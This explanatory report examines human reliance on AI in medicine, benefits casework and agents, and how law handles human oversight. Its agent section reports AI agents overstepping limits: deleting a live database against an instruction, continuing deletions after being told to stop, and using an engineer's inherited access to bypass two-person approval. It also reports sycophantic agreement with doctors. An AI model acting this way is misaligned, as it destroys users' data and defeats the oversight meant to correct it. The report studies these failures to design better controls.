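Going second affected the AI as well. In a sample of cases where the doctor had answered first, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. This happened even though the researchers had told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues compare this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A doctor who takes this agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident. To avoid this, a system could analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer and hide its own until the doctor has committed to one.

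### Warnings about a particular output

None of these designs shows people which outputs are most likely to be wrong. Buijsman and colleagues propose warnings that give a person a specific reason to doubt an output. One kind flags cases very unlike the system's training data, where errors are more likely. Software for detecting such outliers already exists. Another kind points to a fact the system has not taken into account. For example, NarxCare could mark prescriptions from vets so a doctor would know to ask about the patient's dog.

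Both change the step before the decision, when a person either accepts an output or stops to examine it. Buijsman and colleagues expect them to help but acknowledge that "empirical evidence is still wanting". The closest evidence is about more general signs of uncertainty. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". However, such a general phrase gives the person nothing specific to check, and it helps only if the model is more often uncertain when it is wrong.

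In an invented example, a system handles 1,000 cases and makes 50 errors. An outlier warning flags 100 of the cases as unusual, and 20 of these are errors. Someone who checks only the flagged cases finds an error in one of every five, compared with one in 20 if they checked at random. But the other 30 errors have no flag, and people may check unflagged cases less carefully as a result. Anyone who caught more than 20 of the 50 errors without the warnings will catch fewer if they now check only the flagged cases.

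In this example, 80 of the 100 flags are also false, and staff who already get too many sepsis alerts may learn to ignore another symbol. A trial would need to count both the errors people catch in flagged cases and the errors they miss in unflagged ones.

### Giving the person a separate role

A person whose main job is to correct an AI faces the problems that Bainbridge described in plant operators. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model had written the first draft of their report. They recommend giving people work to do independently from beginning to end.

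Breast screening provides the best test of this. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram without seeing each other's opinion. If either finds something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) added an AI as a third independent reader for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital (*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). The radiologists could not see its result while they read the images. Because all three read every woman's images, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

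| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

One radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), so a hospital could halve the radiologists' initial reading without finding fewer cancers. The radiologist also keeps practising and forms an initial opinion without the AI's influence. But the trial could not count cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed. The radiologists could also see the AI's score and marks when they discussed whether to call a woman back, so the AI could influence their decision then.

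Still, the AI could not send anyone for tests by itself. The readers flagged 6,002 women, and the radiologists called back 1,716. In a later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that women called back after a flag from the AI were more likely to have cancer than those called back after a flag from a radiologist. The AI's flags may have been better, or the radiologists may have been more sceptical of them and acted only on the most convincing.

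Later results also favour this arrangement. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that the Swedish team found more cancers and called fewer women back after replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in 2023. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study in which one human reader and an AI also found more cancers than two human readers.

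But screening can work well without independence. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that this detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* adds that the design reduced radiologists' workload by 44%, and cites a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

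This is stronger evidence about patients than the Stockholm study, because the researchers assigned women at random and followed them between screenings. Having radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's marks therefore has no proven advantage in accuracy over showing them the marks. The argument for it is that radiologists keep forming their own judgements, but no screening trial has yet shown how much that protects their skills.

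In Stockholm, the AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, so a hospital might save money by letting it do all the initial reading. This would weaken the radiologists' role, because they would see only the women the AI had flagged and would have no chance to notice a cancer it had missed.

A system in a car can guide the driver instead of driving while the person watches. It changes the resistance of the accelerator and nudges the steering wheel towards the speed and direction it has calculated, so the driver feels the advice but still has to steer. According to Buijsman and colleagues, people who trust a self-driving car more take longer to react, while guidance of this kind does not slow drivers' reactions. However, drivers lose the chance to rest, which is much of the appeal of automation. Quick reactions also don't show that a driver would resist a nudge in the wrong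 direction.

### Two versions of a sepsis alert

A hospital could combine several of these ideas in its sepsis alert. The table compares a conventional alert with a hypothetical version in which nurses give their own judgement first.

| | Alert first | Separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check | The nurse records temperature, pulse and so on | The nurse also records whether she is worried about sepsis, before she sees the score |
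| What the screen then shows | Nothing, unless the score crosses the threshold | The score and the latest changes in the patient's readings |
| Score calculated without a blood count | Looks like any other score | Carries a warning that it may be unreliable |
| Nurse and score disagree | The nurse acts on the alert or dismisses it | A doctor looks at the patient |
| Very high score between checks | The alert appears at once | The alert appears at once |
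| Software stops working | No alerts appear, which may look reassuring | The nurse sees at the next check that there is no score |

Suppose nurses working alone would notice 60% of septic patients, and the score also catches 60%. If nurses simply follow the score, the ward catches 60%. If they judge separately and their misses are unrelated to the score's, both miss the same patient in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, so the ward catches 84%. The real figure would probably be lower because some patients are hard for both to recognise.

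False alarms also add up. If the nurse and the score each wrongly flag 10% of the other patients, together they flag up to 20%, and doctors have to see them all. In the Stockholm trial, radiologists discussed the flags and dismissed most of them. A ward with few doctors at night might not manage that, but it could ask a second nurse to look at flagged patients first.

The extra question takes time too. On a ward with 24 patients and a check every four hours, ten seconds per answer comes to 24 minutes of nursing time a day. The greater risk is that busy nurses will tick "not worried" for everyone without thinking. But the answers would give the hospital the first judgements it needs to measure appropriate reliance.

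The trials described above tested only parts of this design, and in settings other than a hospital ward. A hospital could try the whole design on some wards and compare how soon patients got treatment, how many false alarms doctors handled and how often nurses correctly disagreed with the score.

### Controls for systems that act

An AI agent can carry out an action itself, so the person using it may not see a recommendation first. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, defined broadly to include chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 incidents the user took part in each step, and in the other 242 the agent did much of the work by itself. The researchers found the same 12 kinds of failure in both groups, but when agents worked by themselves, the harm was more often an action that nobody could undo. They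 conclude that users needed controls between handing over the whole task and switching the agent off, and that few interfaces offered them.

These controls can limit an agent before it starts, stop it while it works or reverse what it has done. The cases below come from the incident reports, and the last column lists controls that might have helped.

| What happened | A possible control |
|---|---|
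| A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 | Permission to search but not to pay |
| Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to change nothing | A lock that keeps the agent out of the live database |
| An OpenClaw agent went on deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop from her phone, and more than 200 were lost | A stop button that cuts off the agent's access |
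| Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache | Deleted files go to a folder from which the user can restore them |

The Replit case shows why a typed prohibition may not be enough. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent receives a prohibition in the same way as its other instructions and may weigh it against them. A lock works however the agent interprets its instructions. A person also needs time to stop an agent. In another incident, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, so only a limit set in advance could have helped.

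Approval steps can also fail. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its coding agent Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Designers must therefore ensure that an agent cannot use its owner's authority to approve its own work.

These incidents show what people could not do when something went wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because agents with good controls may cause few reported incidents. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether intermediate controls would have prevented the harm. An experiment could test this by giving people the same agent and task with different controls, and counting how many unwanted actions people prevented or reversed.

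More controls are not always better, because people who are asked to approve every step an agent takes will probably start doing so by rote, as they did with web cookies. A more promising design would let the agent search and draft freely but require approval before it spends money, deletes something permanently or contacts another person. Under that design, the journalist would have received a list of egg prices and decided whether to buy any.

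## How can people stay able to work without the system?

A good interface helps people judge a system's advice, but it doesn't help when the system is down and can't replace judgement they have lost. People keep that judgement mainly by practising without the system, and an organisation can only find out whether they have kept it by testing them. Nobody has time to practise everything, so the organisation first has to choose which skills to keep. Airlines have used this kind of practice for a long time, but even their evidence that it works is incomplete.

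### Which skills are worth keeping

Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, says in AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, that he can no longer read a map, "and that's fine". Whether it is fine to lose a skill depends on the answers to five questions:

1. How likely is someone to need the skill when the system is unavailable?
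2. How bad would it be if they failed?
3. How fast does the skill fade without practice?
4. Could another person or system step in soon enough?
5. Does anyone need the skill to judge the system's output?

The table applies them to three skills.

| | Nurse noticing that a patient is getting worse | Accountant working out fixed assets by hand | Driver reading a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need without the system | In every outage | Rare, mainly when the firm changes software | Rare |
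| Harm from failure | The patient may die | Wrong accounts, which the firm can usually correct | A late arrival |
| Fading | Probably fast, since it means keeping track of many small signs | Fast enough that experienced accountants had to relearn it | Possibly fast, but easy to relearn |
| Someone else could step in | Often not in time, especially at night | Yes, an outside accountant within days | Yes, anyone who knows the way |
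| Needed to judge the output | Yes, for every patient | Yes, but a few people can check for the whole firm | Hardly, since an absurd route is usually obvious |
| Decision | Keep it in every nurse | Keep it in a small group | Let it go |

The right approach depends on the job as much as on the skill. An ambulance driver must still arrive on time when the navigation system fails, so an ambulance service might reasonably require its drivers to be able to read maps.

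The fifth question deserves the most weight because people have to judge the system's output every day, while the first four matter mainly when the system is unavailable.

Rare disasters are harder to weigh. If a hospital multiplies the chance of a failure by the harm it would do, a skill that staff need once in ten years may look hardly worth keeping. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, contrast this calculation with a minimum standard, such as staff being able to catch at least half of dangerous errors in any outage. The standard applies however unlikely the outage is, so the hospital doesn't have to estimate the frequency of events it may never have seen.

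### What each measure protects against

Some measures preserve people's judgement, while others only keep the work moving.

| Measure | How it works | Help in an outage | Help with silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Staff decide some real cases alone | Yes | Yes, if they learn whether they were right |
| Simulator sessions | Staff deal with rare or dangerous failures in invented cases | Yes | Yes, if the simulated system sometimes gives wrong outputs |
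| Trainees attempt cases first | The trainee commits to an answer before seeing the system's | Yes, later, because they have learned the task | Yes |
| Regular tests of unaided performance | Staff judge cases with known answers | Shows who is ready | Shows who could recognise an error, but not who would look for it |
| Rotation | Staff take turns in a role without the system | Yes, if every shift includes someone in practice | Some |
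| Downtime drills | A manager switches the system off and the office carries on | Yes | No |
| Paper or local backups | Staff keep recent records and forms that work offline | Yes | No, and the records may contain the system's errors |
| Second supplier | The office switches to another company's system | Yes, unless both depend on the same cloud | Little, unless staff compare the two outputs |

If a hospital's nurses can't tell whether a sepsis model's scores are right, switching to a second model during an outage doesn't solve that problem. Switching also takes preparation, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends connecting AI models through an interface that lets a firm replace the provider. It also argues that a manual fallback is a safeguard only if the firm staffs it, keeps those people competent and exercises it often. It calls the fallback "fictional" if the firm has dismantled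 the manual process, even if the firm's documents still include it.

Drills show how much work an office can handle without the system. A manager at the invented benefits office might learn from a drill that cases arrive faster than caseworkers can process them on their own, and decide in advance to handle emergency payments first and postpone routine reviews.

During an outage, staff can also send more doubtful cases to a specialist, so that they miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. In a model by Gan and Gan, the least practised staff caught 21.5% of errors at the start of an outage when they wrongly flagged 5% of sound cases, and 50.6% when they wrongly flagged 20%. A ward with enough doctors could do the same by asking them to see more patients. Where a decision can safely wait until the system is back, staff may need very little skill at working without it.

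People who practise with the system switched off know that no help is coming, so they look carefully, but they may stop looking once the system is back on. To practise catching errors the system gives no warning of, they need sessions in which it is on and someone has planted wrong outputs.

### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines to give them more practice at hand flying, both in simulators and on ordinary flights (*Flightpath Management*, 2022). It recommends that pilots sometimes fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and possibly the entire flight. The captain decides when this is sensible, considering the weather, traffic, time of day and the state of the crew and aircraft. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night.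 It also opposes quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

People can easily practise without using the skill they need to maintain. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director still relies on a computer to work out which way to steer. The FAA therefore recommends practising with different combinations of aids, including none at all. This makes sense because the Boeing 747 pilots' hand-flying had held up better than their navigation. A nurse can do the equivalent by assessing a patient before seeing the system's score.

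The FAA's advice and its European counterpart, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), are not binding, but American law does require some practice. Gan and Gan cite a rule that airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Training must also include hand-flown exercises, such as recovering from a stall, taking off with a failed engine and flying without reliable speed readings, as the crew of Air France 447 had to.

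Pilots also take regular simulator tests, every six months according to Wachter. The FAA warns that many of the required hand-flying exercises are so familiar to pilots that they may not measure skill in other situations. The Air France copilots' practice with stall warnings had this weakness. The FAA suggests surprising pilots, for example with an approach by eye from 20 miles out, without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

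The evidence that practice works is encouraging but indirect. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted how well they flew a precise approach by hand better than total flying experience did. However, the study could not rule out that pilots who are good at flying by hand choose to do it more often. ICAO's *RASG-PA Safety Advisory 10B* reports a survey with 5,650 respondents, which concluded that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice, but the survey collected the opinions of people who know the job and did not measure skill.

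In 2013, the FAA began urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improved pilots' flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

To keep active status, American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every operator also takes an operating test each year. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test and a supervised return for those who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the errors people need to catch, not on hours, because an operator can sit through a shift without learning anything.

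### Hospitals and medical schools in 2026

Some hospitals have started to set their own rules for using AI. At the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, staff must be able to do a task without AI before they may use a tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. If the hospital tests people properly, this should ensure that they learn the skill in the first place. It does less to prevent deskilling, because people can still get worse after they qualify. Banner Health, another American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees get it, as Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*.

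Medical educators pay more attention to whether students think before they consult AI. According to the AAMC article, Youngjin Cho of the University of Georgia recommends that students use their brain first and check AI second. At George Washington University, Rohini Ganjoo sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. A committee at the University of Missouri considered assignments in which students separate the accurate parts of an AI's output from the made-up parts. Students probably need both kinds of practice, because solving problems alone prepares them for an outage and finding an AI's mistakes prepares them for errors the system doesn't flag.

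Wachter suggests that AI tools should periodically test or coach their users. A system that reads scans could, for example, hide its result on one scan in fifty until the doctor has recorded their own reading. The hospital would then have a regular record of how well its doctors read scans unaided, and patients would still benefit from the AI.

Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, object that most policies cover a whole group of trainees, while each trainee decides alone whether to open an AI tool for the task at hand. They propose sorting tasks into four groups:

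- **Substitute:** the AI does a task that the trainee doesn't know how to do and that needs none of the trainee's judgement.
- **Complement:** a trainee who already knows the work uses AI to do more than either could alone.
- **Aid:** the AI offers support, but the trainee does the reasoning.
- **Non-negotiable:** the trainee works with human experts and without AI.

A task can change groups as the trainee learns. On this view, much overreliance comes from putting a task in the wrong group, such as when a trainee hands over a diagnosis they should have reasoned through. The proposal is more permissive than the Brooklyn rule because it lets AI do some tasks that the trainee can't. It also requires trainees to judge their own ability accurately. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had done with virtual patients.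 Supervisors should probably sort the tasks until trainees can judge themselves better.

The use of AI is well ahead of policy. In a recent survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools, but 97.1% had received no formal instruction in it. There is little evidence yet on whether any of these hospital or teaching policies preserves skill.

### Unaided performance as a measure of readiness

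How well staff perform with AI reveals little about how well they could perform without it, so they need to be tested without it, just as a hospital tests its backup generators. In Gan and Gan's model, organisations bear the full cost of their errors and choose how much practice to pay for. With a weak automated checker, staff and checker together caught 86.8% of errors, and staff caught 75.0% when the checker first failed. With an excellent checker, the figures were 99.3% and 21.5%, because practice no longer seemed worth paying for. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the model shows that staff in a well-run organisation can lose the ability to work without AI even if no one is careless.

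To measure readiness, an organisation can give staff new cases with known answers and plant errors in some of them. It has to count false alarms as well as misses, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan combine the two in a standard measure of how well people tell flawed cases from sound ones:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound cases wrongly flagged)

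Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For staff who catch 50% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound cases, *d′* is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. To catch 90% of errors at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a *d′* of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93.

With 100 flawed and 100 sound cases, the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish 1.65 from 2.93. But a fall from catching 50% of errors to 40% would change *d′* by only 0.25, which could easily be chance. A small ward would therefore need to pool results from many nurses or compare tests over several years.

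The test cases also need variety. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation that regularly switches the AI off and measures performance on familiar tasks, harder versions of them and an unfamiliar mix. Staff who do well only on familiar cases may struggle if an unusual event causes the system to fail.

Asking people whether they feel ready is a poor substitute for testing them. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reanalyses five studies with 1,074 participants. In one test, a tutorial in logical reasoning made people better at assessing themselves, but their performance under difficult conditions stayed about the same. In another, the AI's quality declined partway through, and people's performance dropped sharply, then only partly recovered. This suggests a readiness test should continue for some time after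 the failure begins.

### Recovering skill after a withdrawal

Managers sometimes plan to retrain staff if they lose the system, but retraining can take effect too late. Suppose a team needs a skill level of 100 to work safely, loses 10% of its skill every month, and gets no benefit from new training until the fifth month. A team that starts at 100 will be down to 73 by the fourth month. To stay at 100 or above, it would need to start at 100/0.9³, or about 137. As Gan and Gan put it, "a promise to retrain is not a reserve". The months are invented, and staff who do the work by hand during the outage may lose less skill. Even so, the first decisions after the system is lost always depend on skill that people already have.

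Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but point out that an emergency may not leave time even for relearning. A nurse, for example, has to recognise sepsis during the shift in which it appears and can't extend the deadline as an accounting firm can.

When a firm withdraws a system for good, it may have lost the people who could teach the old method. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls the lost expertise "capability debris" and argues that organisations wrongly expect it to return by itself. The records may also still contain the system's scores and labels, so a caseworker who goes back to deciding by hand could still be relying on the abandoned system's judgements.

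Evidence about what happens after a system is withdrawn is scarce. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool to rate job applicants, but dropped it after failing to correct its bias against women. According to Frimpong, no independent account shows how the tool affected recruiters' judgement afterwards. The case of the accountants who lost their software provides somewhat better evidence. Before withdrawing a system, an organisation could avoid some of the difficulty by having staff work without it for a few weeks and checking their work against its output.

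### Who bears the cost of practice

If a system improves decisions, the people whose cases staff use for practice without it may get worse ones. In trials, AI raised adenoma detection rates by about 8 percentage points. A clinic that examined 100 patients without AI to keep its doctors in practice would therefore find no adenoma in about eight patients in whom AI would have helped to find one. The benefit of that practice would go mostly to future patients.

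In the invented benefits office, staff at first get 15% of cases wrong when they work alone and 2% when they have the system. If they decided 500 cases a year alone for practice, they would make about 65 extra mistakes. Dependence eventually causes 167 extra mistakes a year, so practice would have to prevent about two fifths of those to be worthwhile, and nobody knows whether it would.

Staff can practise their own judgement and keep most of the system's benefit if they decide first and then see its output before anyone acts. A caseworker can practise this way on a real claim, and the family still benefits from the system's check. A radiologist can do the same with a scan. This is harder when people must judge and act at the same time, as in surgery, or when any delay is dangerous.

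Simulation lets people practise without harming anyone, including on failures that nobody would cause on purpose. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in ordinary work. A simulated patient also may not get worse as slowly and confusingly as a real one. For scans and benefit claims, old cases with known outcomes are a good compromise because they are real and practising on them can't harm anyone.

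Airlines sensibly have pilots practise engine failures in a simulator and hand-flying on ordinary flights when conditions allow. A hospital could likewise use simulation for emergencies and have staff practise without the AI on real patients only where it adds little or someone can check the result in time. If the hospital wants to withhold a tool that would probably help a patient, it should tell the patient why and let them refuse.

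## What do laws require about human control of AI-assisted decisions?

The main laws on AI-assisted decisions require that a person can overrule the system, or that the people it affects can challenge the result. They don't require anyone to be able to work without the system, although American law does make airline pilots keep in practice. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but its oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

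### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding on public benefits or rating people's credit, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

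Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, concerns design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
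- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 is unusual for a law in naming a psychological bias, but it requires only awareness of it, and even training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed suggestions. The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

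The power to override a system does little good if an employer discourages staff from using that power. Article 26 of the EU AI Act therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker arguably lacks authority if ignoring a score would get them into trouble, and arguably lacks support if they have forty files to clear by evening. But the Act sets no maximum workload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

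"Competence" could be read to include the ability to judge a case without the system, since people need some of that ability to recognise a bad output. However, Article 26 doesn't mention unaided performance or require practice or tests.

### Which duties apply now

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The position in December 2026 is as follows.

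| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Organisations take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Deployers explain certain decisions based on high-risk systems (Article 86) | Since 2 August 2026, but possibly without effect yet |
| Articles 14 and 26, for the uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
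| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| The same duties, for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The duty on staff understanding is the only one in the table that clearly binds deployers today. It originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they need only support its development, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

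It is unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page on *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus did not change. But the right covers only high-risk systems from Annex III, and the EU postponed the rule that makes those systems high-risk. A court might therefore decide that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

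If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged credit model indefinitely without having to comply. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

A sepsis alert sold in Europe would probably count as a medical device, so Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act would cover it from August 2028. These articles give almost no protection to someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job. Such general advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act does not treat people who use AI for private purposes as deployers.

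### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

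Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by paying someone to approve every output. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts, and the banks decide whether to lend. One bank refused a loan to OQ, who brought the case, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score.

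The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It noted that a poor score from SCHUFA led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. On a narrower reading, SCHUFA would only have prepared the bank's decision, and the company that knew how the score came about could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the last step to a bank. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains.

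The court's judgment addressed a gap that arises when one organisation calculates the score and another uses it. If a benefits agency does both, the simpler question is whether its caseworker took a real part in the decision. The court also didn't say how strongly the score must influence the decision. Agreement rates are the easiest evidence to collect, but they don't show whether anyone checked the files.

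### The British test and an American rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Article 22A*. Profiling means using personal data automatically to assess or predict things about someone, as a fraud score does.

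A caseworker who copies the score would probably fail both the British test and the European one. The tests could give different results for a caseworker who reads each file and phones the applicant but still follows the score almost every time. This looks like meaningful involvement under the British test, but the score may have enough influence to count as the decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

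EU and UK law differ more in how they treat solely automated decisions than in how they define them. The EU prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies. The UK generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The UK keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

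In the United States, a constitutional rule that predates modern AI imposes some similar requirements. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments. Recipients must get notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them in person. An impartial official must then decide based on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result. An agency would struggle to meet this standard with a score that nobody could explain. But the rule doesn't extend to all benefits, and in 1976 the court allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a full hearing.

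### Whom the rules protect

| Rule | Whom it mainly protects | What it means for the person deciding | Must that person be able to work without the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People the system could harm | They must have the means to disagree with it and stop it | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | People the system could harm | They must have competence, training, authority and support | Not expressly |
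| GDPR, Article 22 | The person decided about | They must take a real part if the decision is not to count as automated | No |
| UK, Article 22A | The person decided about | Their involvement must be meaningful if the decision is not to count as automated | No |
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | The person receiving welfare | They must hear the other side and give reasons | No |

These rules protect a caseworker's or doctor's autonomy only where this helps to protect someone else, and none of them gives either a right to use their own judgement. This is defensible because the applicant usually has more to lose, but it explains why the laws contain so little about skill. Margondai and colleagues object that most accounts of meaningful human control assume people are always able to take over. By 2030, a caseworker who has followed scores for years could still have full legal power to override one but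 lack a good basis for doing so. A practice requirement like the one for nuclear reactor operators would address this.

### A benefits decision under each rule

Suppose a woman in an EU country receives income support. In December 2026 she gives the wrong month for the end of her last job on a routine form. The agency's software, bought in 2025, detects that the date conflicts with her employer's records and gives her a fraud score of 82 out of 100. A caseworker sees the score and stops her payment.

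Stopping the payment has a legal effect, so Article 22 of the GDPR may apply. If the caseworker looked only at the score, the agency has probably made a solely automated decision, and it needs a national law that authorises such decisions and includes safeguards. If the caseworker opened the file, compared the dates and considered an innocent explanation, Article 22 does not apply because a person judged the case, even if they judged it badly or reached the wrong conclusion.

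The EU intends to treat this kind of software as high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, includes software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud, even when a person then investigates. It explains that a flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or refusal. Because the agency's software predates the Act's duties for such systems, the agency may have until August 2030 to comply. After that, the caseworker must have the training and authority to disregard the score of 82, and the agency must tell the woman that it uses the system.

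She could also ask what part the score played and what the main elements of the decision were. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out in a commentary that this right under Article 86 applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide an explanation. The right will therefore matter most when a caseworker really made the decision and the score was one consideration.

In Britain, the agency would have to show that the caseworker was meaningfully involved, or else let the recipient respond and have a person review the decision. In the United States, if the payment was welfare of the kind in *Goldberg*, she could bring a letter from her employer to a hearing before the money stopped.

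Under the AI Act, software that summarises a person's file may be treated differently from software that scores it. One of the Commission's examples, a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, is exempt from the high-risk rules partly because the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. But a case handler in a hurry may read only the summary, skipping the review that helps justify the exemption.

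### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, has made the best-known argument against relying on such reviews. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't. These policies can do harm, because an agency may adopt a flawed system it would otherwise have rejected and defend it by pointing to the person who reviews each case. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people see oversight "as a panacea".

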